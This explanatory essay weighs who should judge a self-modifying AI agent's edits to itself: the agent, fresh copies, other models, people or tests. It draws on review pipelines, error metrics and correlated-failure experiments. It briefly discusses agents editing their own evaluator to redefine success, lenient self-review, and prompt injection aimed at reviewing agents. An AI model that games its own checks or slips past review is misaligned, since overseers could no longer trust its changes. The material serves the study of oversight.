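# A copy of the agent, or another agent, as the judge of an agent's own changes

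## How an agent changes itself and who can judge the change

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by letting a language model choose actions and see their results. Willison's shorter definition, in *What is agentic engineering?*, is that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that searches a folder of code for a word. A chatbot built on the same model answers a question and waits, whereas an agent such as Claude Code can, according to Anthropic, read a user's files, run commands and make changes whether or not the user is watching.

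An agent consists mostly of text and code, which coding agents edit well. An agent can therefore rewrite parts of itself, and researchers have built systems that do so repeatedly without an engineer approving each edit. Something still has to decide which edits to keep. This decision matters more than it does in ordinary software because an agent that keeps a bad edit then uses it to write the next one. The judge could be the agent itself, a copy of it, an agent built on another model, a person, or a test the agent cannot change.

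### What an agent can change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). θ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Σ is the scaffold, the software around the model, also called the harness. The scaffold, Σ = (p, m, T, g), consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

An agent can change its weights by collecting its successful attempts at a task and training the model on them. Changing its prompts, memory, tools or control logic only requires editing a file. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives an example of a prompt change. Its model Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to web searches, which skewed the results, and engineers fixed this by rewording the description of the search tool that the model reads. For memory, Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026)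 reproduces notes that Claude wrote for its own later use while playing Pokémon, including a reminder that the bag holds at most 20 items. For tools, the coding agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) wrote itself a symbol locator, which finds the line where a program defines a given function or variable. Control logic includes rules about when to act, such as a rule that cancels any file edit containing a syntax error.

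All of these edits outlast the task. An agent also revises its plan as it works, but the plan is lost when the session ends. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) makes the same distinction and singles out two kinds of lasting change for extra suspicion: edits to whatever part of the system proposes the edits, and edits to the evaluator, which change the definition of success. Agents also change work that people give them, such as a customer's code. Those changes need to be judged too, but a mistake in them stays in the code and does not become part of the agent.

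### Propose, evaluate, keep

In each round of the loop, the agent proposes a change, a judge evaluates it, and the system keeps or discards it at a step engineers call the gate. The next round starts from whatever the system kept. In Robeyns and colleagues' system, each new version of the agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, and the version with the best score so far (a weighted mix of accuracy, cost and time) writes the next one.

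A gate can combine several checks. The research agent in *Infinity Machine* (2026) proposes one edit at a time, with a written statement of the evidence for it and the failures it should fix. A program that the agent may not alter first confirms that the edit touches only permitted files, and no more than 12 of them. It then scores the edited agent on two sets of tasks, one of them held out. The edit is accepted if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the old cost. A person reviews any gain above 0.3, which seems wise because a gain that large may well come from a fault in the scoring.

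### Two uses of a copy

"Let the agent start a copy of itself to check the change" can mean two different things, and people discussing self-improvement often confuse them.

A copy of the agent can read the text of a change and give an opinion on it. The copy can also be a test subject that works on tasks with the change applied while something else scores the results, in which case the copy isn't the judge. An objection to one use often doesn't apply to the other. A copy that reads the change may be too lenient toward work like its own, while a test may use too few tasks or the wrong ones.

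Having a model read a new version of an agent also costs less than running it. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, report a cost of about $0.044 for one comparison, in which a model reads two versions and picks the better. Each new version goes through up to ten comparisons, for a total of up to about $0.44. Running it on 50 programming tasks costs about $6.00 and takes about 2.6 hours of processor time. They therefore use the comparisons to decide which versions to run. *Rehearse* (2026) takes the same approach to machine-learning research, where a judge ranks the candidate changes and only the top one gets a full training run.

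At one extreme, the agent in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changed itself without trying the changes on tasks. It read its candidate changes and combined the compatible ones, and the only tests were mechanical checks that the program still worked. Its score on a 60-task coding benchmark rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two systems that did run their candidates on tasks scored 86.7% and 88.3%, a lead of less than two tasks.

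The household-task agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) is at the other extreme. At night it runs itself with and without an edit on the same tasks and random seeds, then confirms the result on tasks withheld from it during the search. It kept one of the many edits it wrote.

### Five judges, and what each shares with the author

The agent can judge the change in the same conversation in which it made it, which is called same-session self-review, or it can start a fresh copy, a new session of the same model. Starting a fresh copy is easy because a language model retains nothing between calls. Anthropic explains that the harness has to resend the whole history at every turn, so a fresh copy is just a call without that history. In Claude Code, the fresh copy is usually a subagent, which, according to Anthropic, has its own context window, instructions and permissions. Anthropic's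 *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users who need an unbiased analysis to ask for a subagent that has not seen the discussion.

A different-model reviewer is a judging agent that runs on another model, usually from another developer. The other possible judges are a person and outside measurement. Outside measurement means judging the change by tests or the state of the world, using only evidence that the agent did not write and cannot alter.

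Judges do not divide cleanly into internal and external, because a judge can be independent in some ways and not in others. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) separates four ways in which a reviewing model can be independent of the author: it has not seen the conversation, it has not reviewed the same work before, it does not rank below the author in some hierarchy, and it runs on a different model. Engineers met the same problem long before language models. NASA's software handbook divides the independence of an outside verifier into technical, managerial and financial independence, so a contractor with its own methods may still depend on the project's budget. The table below extends these distinctions slightly. In it, "interests" covers anything that inclines a judge to approve, whether instructions, training or money.

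| Judge | Conversation | Weights | Training data | Evidence | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-session self-review | All of it | Same | Same | Everything the author saw | Same instruction to finish the task |
| Fresh copy | None | Same | Same | The change, plus whatever the author passes on | No task to finish, but the same trained habits |
| Different-model reviewer | None, unless the author passes it on | Different | Unknown overlap | The change, plus whatever the author passes on | No task to finish; habits from another developer's training |
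| Person | As much as the person reads | None | None | Whatever the person looks at | Often ordered the work and may face a deadline |
| Outside measurement | None | None in the scoring, though the agent under test runs on them | None, unless the test tasks were in it | Results on tasks the author did not write | Those of whoever chose the tests |

The evidence column is easy to overlook. A reviewer that reads the author's own summary of a change is less independent of the author, whether it is a fresh copy of the agent or comes from another company.

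Chen and colleagues put a number on the degree of sharing. Suppose a judge's score for a version of the agent is its true quality, plus a systematic bias b (a liking for long or polished code, say), plus noise. A second judge, brought in to audit the result, has the same bias multiplied by a coefficient λ. Averaged over the noise, the gain that the auditor reports is then too high by

λ × (b of the final version − b of the first version).

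If a change adds ten points' worth of polish without improving the code, the original judge (λ = 1) reports a gain of ten points, an auditor with λ = 0.4 reports a gain of four, and only an auditor with λ = 0 reports no gain. Knowing that the auditor comes from a different developer is not enough to determine λ, because models from different families can share a bias. Estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to that bias, such as a program that directly checks the property in question.

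### The two errors of a gate

A gate can keep a bad change or reject a good one. For a judge that works by pointing out faults, three counts matter: the real faults it reports (true positives), the complaints that correspond to no real fault (false positives) and the faults it misses (false negatives). From these come the usual measures:

- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of complaints that are justified;
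- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of real faults that the judge reports;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single figure that is high only when both are.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6 and had fresh copies of the same model look for them. The average review made 4.5 findings, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. That gives a precision of about 31%, a recall of about 28% and an F1 a little under 30%. The true precision may be higher, because a finding that points to a real fault nobody planted still counts as false.

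When a judge decides which changes to accept, low recall means it accepts many of the bad ones, and low precision means many of the changes it rejects are good. If 20 of 100 proposed edits are bad, and the judge flags 16 of the bad ones and 8 of the good ones, its precision is 67%, its recall 80% and its F1 73%. If only 5 of the 100 are bad and the judge flags the same share of bad and good edits as before, it flags 4 bad edits and 9 or 10 good ones, and its precision drops to about 30%. The same judge can therefore look reliable when an author makes many bad edits and too strict when the author makes few.

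F1 also weights both errors equally, which rarely suits an agent that edits itself. Rejecting a good edit wastes a round, while accepting a bad one affects later rounds too. The tolerance of 0.03 in *Infinity Machine* is one way to balance the two errors. An edit that truly lowers performance by 0.02 can pass, but one unlucky run does not make a harmless edit fail.

### One edit to a search tool

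Suppose a coding agent has a search tool that returns a compact list of every match. The agent rewrites the tool to show one match at a time, with the surrounding code, and adds commands to move to the next or previous match. It reasons that this will let it start editing as soon as it sees the right lines.

An agent that reviews its own edit in the same session still has the reasoning behind the edit in its context, and will probably approve it. Models tend to rate an action more favourably when the conversation shows it as their own, which is called self-attribution bias.

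A fresh copy of the agent sees only the changed lines. It might notice that the "next" command crashes after the last match, but it runs on the same weights as the author, so the hunch that more context helps will probably seem as sensible to it as it did to the author. A reviewer running on a different model might catch another mistake or doubt the hunch. But it is still only reading code, and once someone has fixed the crash, the code does what its author intended.

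A person may well like the edit, because text editors such as Vim and VSCode search this way. The person sees the edit only if something drew attention to it. This is one source of human selection bias, the distortion that comes from people choosing what to look at and what to keep.

*SWE-agent* (2024) tested a search tool that shows matches one at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark of real software bugs. The agent fixed 12.0% of the bugs with this tool, 15.7% with no search tool, and 18.0% with a tool that returned a compact list of matches. With the one-at-a-time tool, the agent tended to call "next" until it had inspected every match, which used up its budget or its context window. A reader would have found no bug in the tool, because the harm came from how the model used it.

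GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and a current one might stop paging sooner, but finding out requires running the test again, not just reading the code. In *Let Agents Design How They Search*, An, Jung and colleagues (2026) had one agent write ten successive versions of another agent's search tools and instructions. They scored each version by running it on 30 questions, then tested the best one on 800 questions not used to choose it. Its accuracy was 78.4%, against 71.6% with the original tools.

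Relying on measurement can also lead to gate errors. When the agent of Robeyns and colleagues added its symbol locator, its score at finding symbols rose from 0.33 to 0.40, and its score on 50 software bugs rose from 0.27 to 0.47. But on the same bugs, later versions scored 0.44, 0.27 and 0.53 in consecutive rounds, so a single jump of 0.20 could be luck. The next three versions after the locator was added all scored 0.44 or above, which is better evidence that it helped.

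People who build and study these systems take four positions on who or what should decide whether to keep an agent's changes to itself. Some think the agent should judge them, or start a fresh copy to do so, because it knows the work and can look at every edit. Others prefer a separate agent, ideally running on another developer's model, because an author and its copies are prone to miss the same faults. A third group would leave the decision to people, since the agent works for them and they know what they wanted from it. A fourth would rely on test results instead of anyone's opinion, keeping a change only if the changed agent does measurably better on tasks it did not write.

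## The case for the agent or a fresh copy of it as judge

When an agent finishes a change, its context holds the user's instructions, the files it read, the errors it ran into and the approaches it gave up. Suppose a user mentions early in a session that one large customer still runs an old version of the software, and the agent adds an odd-looking workaround for that customer. The agent knows why the workaround is there, but a reviewer who sees only the changed lines may well ask to have it removed.

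Human reviewers often lack this kind of knowledge. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of a system, and 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

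A fresh copy lacks some of this knowledge, but it is also less influenced by the reasoning of the agent that made the change. That agent can still pass on the user's instructions word for word, so the copy knows what the change is for without being told that it is good.

### Speed and cost

For an agent that changes itself over many rounds, waiting for a person can take longer than all the other work. Monperrus writes in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that feedback from a human reviewer routinely takes more than a day. At one day per review, ten rounds take ten days. Anthropic's Code Review, a product in which a team of agents examines each change, takes about 20 minutes on average according to daily.dev, so ten rounds take a little over three hours. Each review costs $15–25, which is far more than the roughly four cents Fu and colleagues paid for a single comparison, but less than an hour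 of most engineers' time.

The volume of code is the other difficulty. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) explains that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, and agents have reversed this. At Meta, according to *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the lines of code in each human-submitted change rose by 106%. If both figures describe the same changes, reviewers have about three times as much to read per developer. The share of changes they review within 24 hours is falling. Anthropic's main code base took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*), an increase that no company could match by hiring reviewers.

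It is less clear that AI review relieves the people who still have to approve changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded teams may have been the quickest to adopt AI review, which would hide a benefit. But it suggests that adding an AI reviewer doesn't solve the problem if every human approval is kept.

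### Whether finding a fault is easier than avoiding one

Supporters of self-review expect checking code to be easier than writing it, just as checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 is easier than finding those two factors. An author has to satisfy every requirement at once, while a reviewer can look for one kind of fault at a time and needs only one input that breaks the program to show that it is faulty. The comparison is imperfect because no equally quick check shows that a program has no faults.

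A copy may also catch mistakes that the same model made, because language models choose their words partly at random. A model that leaves a file open in one attempt may close it in the next, so a copy has a good chance of catching such slips. It is much less likely to catch a mistake that results from something the model learned incorrectly.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) had a model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, with no extra training. Scores rose by an average of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, including writing dialogue and speeding up code. The method barely helped on school mathematics because the model seldom detected its errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good.

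*Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) gave the agent a memory. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote a note on what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. With GPT-4, this raised the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 80% to 91%. However, the agent did not rely only on its own opinion, since it also ran its code against tests it had written itself.

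Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second, so it spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. When the experimenters used the correct answers to decide which of its answers GPT-4 should revise, accuracy rose to 97.5%, which shows that it could correct some of its mistakes once someone else had found them.

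That result holds for models not trained to check their own work, but training changes it. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) rewarded a Gemini model for improving on its first answer. Its second answers to mathematics problems went from 11.2 percentage points less accurate than its first to 4.4 points more accurate. Developers have since trained reasoning models in related ways, and these models often recheck their steps unprompted. This considerably weakens the 2023 objection, although the Gemini model learned to correct itself from problems with known answers, which an agent editing its own prompts doesn't have.

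Evidence from coding agents is more recent and mostly comes from companies that sell them. Osmani (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that Anthropic tested a separate grader that checked Claude's work against a list of criteria. In these internal tests on generating structured files, the grader raised the success rate by up to 10 points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Some of the benefit may have come from the criteria themselves. Huang and colleagues found that on one of the *Self-Refine* tasks, stating the requirements clearly in the first prompt worked better than rounds of feedback.

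Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that a Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had passed every check in place at the time, so Claude would have improved on existing practice. But Anthropic attributes the bugs to its engineers, so this was a test of Claude reviewing people's code rather than an agent's. The test also doesn't show how many bugs human reviewers had stopped that Claude would have missed.

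A reviewer can also do harm by persuading an author to "fix" code that worked. Imbue (2026), a company with its own AI reviewer, Vet, warns of this but also describes cases in which AI review helped. In one, an agent added a feature to Ansible, a tool for managing servers, and passed 22 of 23 tests. Claude's reviewers pointed out two problems, and Imbue counts this among the cases where a repair after review made a failing test pass. In another, Vet found that a program never recorded that it had finished its set-up, so it repeated the process at every call. The benchmark's tests did not cover this, so an agent that relied on them alone would have missed the fault.

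### "The End of Code Review"

Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that agents should take over the review of most changes. He makes three claims based on earlier research and presents no new experiment.

His first claim is that agents can serve all four purposes of code review at lower cost: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of how its code is changing. On defects, he cites Microsoft research that found human reviewers rarely catch deep logical errors. He argues that an agent can follow data through a whole program, compare a change with the full set of tests and do both for every change without tiring. He says it can also enforce naming conventions and write an explanation of each change for the rest of the team. He adds security, where he says AI scanners already beat many human reviewers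 on standard benchmarks. He makes no separate argument about team awareness, and concedes that colleagues may lose some of the informal conversations through which they learn.

The point about defects is the strongest, because it sets a low bar for agents. His evidence that they meet it is weaker. Much of it concerns SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix a real bug that has already been reported. Agents have become very good at this, and Anthropic now describes the benchmark as saturated, but a reviewer has to notice bugs that nobody has reported.

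Monperrus then argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. He says human reviewers tend to approve plausible code once the tests pass, because careful reading takes too long. Their capacity also stays the same while the agents' output grows, so the queue lengthens and the reviews get worse. He would have an independent agent review the code and bring in a person only when the agent is uncertain or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

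The third claim is that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. He writes that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, while the defects that only a person would catch become fewer as agents improve. But he doesn't estimate how many such defects remain or how much harm they do, and one of them in a payment system could outweigh many saved hours. He also calls agent reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but Anthropic's take 20 minutes, and two reviews of the same change can find different faults because a model's output is partly random.

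One objection he considers is that a model may fail to flag the kind of vulnerability it tends to write. He recommends specialised models for security and, more generally, several agents that may run on different models and must agree before a change is accepted. His paper therefore supports replacing people with agents more than it supports using a copy of the agent that wrote the change.

He also concedes that nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the code for the reviewing agent to follow. A version of this problem arises without an attacker when an agent edits its own prompts, because a copy that reviews a prompt has to read the instructions in it without following them.

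### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

The most detailed public example of a model reviewing its own work is Claude Code. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Wang and co-authors Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt describe the checks that a change goes through before it reaches users.

The first check comes before the author opens a pull request, a formal proposal to merge a change into the shared code. Claude runs the tests, the build (which turns the code into a working program) and a linter, which flags common mistakes and departures from style. A second agent then reviews the changed lines in a fresh context, which is the simplest form of using a fresh copy as judge. Most changes go through at least one such round of review and repair before a person looks at them.

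Once the pull request is open, a server runs the required automatic checks, including tests on several operating systems, and any failure blocks the merge. Several agents also search the change for bugs in parallel. According to Anthropic's documentation, each agent in the version it sells looks for a different class of problem. Other agents, which the team calls verifiers, then vote on every finding, and the author sees only those that pass, in order of severity. The vote filters out false alarms but can't recover a bug that none of the searching agents noticed. A security review runs separately, and an open finding from either review also blocks the merge.

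A classifier then estimates the risk of the change and decides whether two people, one person or nobody must approve it. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a person must always approve changes to some parts of the code, including billing and the program that installs updates, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The team wants most changes to merge with no more than one person involved, and that person may be the author.

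Approved changes enter a merge queue, which repeats the checks on the latest version of the code. New features start behind a flag, a switch that lets the team turn them on or off without changing the code again. Anthropic's employees use them first, then users on the "latest" release channel, and later those on the "stable" channel. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can fix the change, turn off its flag, or revert it (remove it from the code).

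Two of the team's rules deal with faults in the reviewer itself. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and paddo writes that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions another fault, a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code the author hadn't touched. The team also turns every past incident into a test case, and any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model has to raise its score on those cases. So Claude judges changes to the product, but the team relies on outside measurement to judge changes to Claude as a reviewer.

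paddo, a developer who uses a similar process, objects that every AI reviewer in it is Claude, and reports that other companies' models found serious bugs in changes that Claude had passed.

### Merges and reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have gone up. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more pull requests than before.

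No comparable team kept its old process over the same months, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from Claude's reviews. Newer models may have written better code, and agents may have produced a larger proportion of small, safe changes, which seldom need reverting. A team can also switch off a broken feature with a flag or fix it with another change, and neither counts as a revert. Changes merged in late September had little time to go wrong before the figures came out in mid-October. Even if the new process caused the whole improvement, it included tests and human approvals as well as Claude's reviews.

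A fairer trial would skip the Claude reviewers for a random sample of changes and compare their later failures with those of the reviewed changes. The team might be reluctant to do this with real users, but it could compare two versions of the reviewer in the same way at little risk.

### How common the practice is

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The figure doesn't distinguish between organisations that use a fresh copy and those that ask the agent to review its work in the same session. Most have not handed the decision over to the agent. According to Kerner, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Only 14% said their organisations consistently apply clear standards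 for reviewing AI-generated code.

CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate AI reviewer, so it benefits if managers worry about a shortage of human reviewers and about agents that approve their own code. A survey of 377 people, 52 of whom did not finish it, gives only a rough idea of the industry. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, says the company ships most low-risk changes without human review, but sends an engineer's changes to a human reviewer if that engineer has been shipping risky ones without asking for a review.

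### Claude's ratings of its own research

Anthropic also uses Claude to estimate how much of the company's research Claude does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) proposes this estimate as one of three measures that would let the public follow AI development. By this estimate, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February.

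*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its own research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how the company carries out each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude then rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. A task counts as led by AI only if Claude can mostly complete it from a high-level instruction while people just supervise. None of the work reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it.

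If the rating model is too generous to Claude, the 26% is too high. The growth since February is more reliable, because by Chen and colleagues' formula a bias that is the same in both months cancels out of the difference. The bias would not cancel if the rater tends to rate borderline "collaborated" tasks as "led", since there were presumably many more of these tasks in August than in February. The same doubt applies to the success rate in *When AI builds itself*, where a Claude judge decided that Claude Code had succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks. Engineers could test for such a bias by rating a random sample of the tasks themselves, without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company, with access to internal data, and monitor measures of this kind.

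## The case for a different agent as judge

Suppose an agent's review of its own work misses 20% of the bad edits, and a second reviewer also misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, only 20% of 20%, or 4%, of the bad edits get past both. If they miss the same edits, 20% still get through. Advocates of a separate judge expect a copy of the agent to miss most of the edits the agent missed, and a judge with different weights, training and instructions to miss different ones. Companies hire outside auditors for a similar reason. An auditor may know the business less well than the company's own accountants, but hasn't grown used to its odd practices.

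paddo, the developer who objected that every reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude, has replayed real changes from a production code base with several models. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol kept leaving out the same instruction to users, whatever its effort setting, and Claude Sonnet never did so in 80 runs. On another change every model failed. These are a few examples that paddo chose, and they concern writing code. A model might still notice in review a mistake that it tends to make as an author.

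### Forms of separate judge

The simplest way to use a different agent as judge is to choose one from another developer. In paddo's process, Claude reviews a change first, then Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews the same lines.

A panel uses several judges and takes a vote. If three judges each err 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority errs only about 10% of the time. But agreement within a panel proves little by itself, since two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time (Jarmak, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). Giving several copies of a model different job titles doesn't make them independent either. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, don't count role names or voting alone as a checking process.

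In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built an early example of a judge that gathers evidence before it decides. They had three coding agents, all running on GPT-4o, attempt 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. For each requirement, the judge mapped the project, found and opened the relevant files, and decided whether the agent had met it. Three human experts judged the same work and debated their differences until they reached a consensus.

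The judge agreed with that consensus on 84–90% of requirements, depending on which agent's work it was judging. A plain model judge, which could not explore the files, agreed on 60–84%. Even those figures overstate how well the plain judge did. It agreed on 60% for an agent called OpenHands, which met 43% of the requirements, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed on 57%.

Zhuge and colleagues also added the judge's abilities one at a time. On OpenHands' work, agreement rose from 65% to 76% when the judge had a map of the project, to 82% when it could also read files, and to 90% when it could also locate the relevant ones. A memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one wrong verdict led to others. The gains came from letting the judge see more, and a copy of the agent that did the work could use the same tools. The experiment therefore supports using judges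 that investigate, but not running them on a different model.

Later work has extended the idea. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) let judges use tools and inspect the files, databases or office documents that an agent had worked on. This raised their F1 by 0.13 on average over plain model judges, but only to 0.72. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge joins a simulated world as another participant and sets up situations that test the agent. A study by You and colleagues found no consistent advantage for agentic judges on three benchmarks where a judge picks the better of two answers. That may be weak evidence about judging changes, because the judge in those benchmarks sees both answers in full and has less to investigate.

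Developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 followed their instructions well when users tried to override them, but were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved best in Anthropic's tests, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often.

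Most of what Anthropic found matched problems OpenAI was already working on, but Anthropic also tested areas that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing. An outsider can also misjudge an unfamiliar model. Some of OpenAI's tests reused prompts found by attacking its own models, so they could easily miss weaknesses specific to Claude. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automatic grader. The exercise also judged finished models, which is much slower than judging each change as an agent makes it.

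### A log of 51 second reviews

paddo's logs from 20 September to 27 October 2026 contain 51 reviews in which another developer's model examined a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them the other model found at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it, and in 29 it found a serious one. Codex and Grok each noticed that a program counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out. Another bug let one user read another user's files by disguising the slashes in a file path.

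These bugs were worth catching, but the log doesn't show that the reviewer found them because it was a different model. paddo did not run a matched second review by Claude. A fresh copy of Claude might have found many of the same bugs, since two reviews by the same model can differ. paddo's Claude reviews also ran at medium effort, so a more thorough Claude review might have left fewer bugs for the other model to find.

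The count is also rough. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Some code changed between the two reviews, so Claude never had a chance to see some of the bugs. A small model extracted the counts from the review reports, paddo spot-checked them, and nobody independent judged which bugs were serious. To isolate the effect of the model, someone would have to give the same changes to a fresh copy and to other models, with equal effort, and have a judge grade the findings without knowing which model made them.

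### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers tested the argument from independence before AI agents existed. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and the system takes a majority vote on the programs' outputs. The vote works best if teams that never communicate rarely fail on the same input.

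Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

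If the programs fail independently with probabilities p₁ to p₂₇, the chance that two or more fail on the same input is

1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇) is the chance that none fails, and P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)] is the chance that exactly one does. For the failure rates in the experiment, this predicts about 127 such inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, far too many to put down to chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

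Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But about half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct mathematically but goes wrong with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places.

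Eckhardt and Lee had given a theoretical account of this in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer gets input x wrong. Two programmers working separately both fail on a random input with probability

average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x).

If two programs failed independently, the chance of both failing on an input would be the square of the average failure rate. Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no programmer fails on them, and half of all programmers fail on each of the other 1%. The average failure rate is 0.5%, so independence predicts that two programs fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. The actual rate is 0.25%, a hundred times as high.

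The formula also applies to judges, if x is a bad edit and θ(x) is the chance that a judge misses it. Two fresh copies of one model have the same θ, so the full variance of θ adds to the chance that both miss the same bad edit. For two different models, the covariance between their θs replaces the variance. It is small if different edits are hard for each model, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The case for a different model depends on how low that covariance is.

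### Replies to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was too small, that the programs were tested too little and that the students had followed no rigorous process. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the critics' own published definition, and that their programs failed less often than those from the critics' experiments with reported failure rates. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. One programmer with more than ten years' professional experience made faults that coincided with those of a student with none.

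They also point to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs in which one of the critics took part. It too found that failures were not independent. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. A team that relies on two AI reviewers to stop rare, serious bugs has a milder version of this problem, since it would need many such bugs to learn whether both reviewers miss the same ones.

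Shape of Code also suggests that the programs may have shared faults because they shared a specification, but reports no known published study that tests this. Knight and Leveson doubt that this explains their result, because they had already corrected ambiguities that an earlier experiment exposed in the specification.

Voting among three programs written by separate teams still cut the average failure rate, from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004, about a seventeenth. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, it would have fallen much further, to roughly 0.000001, if they had failed independently.

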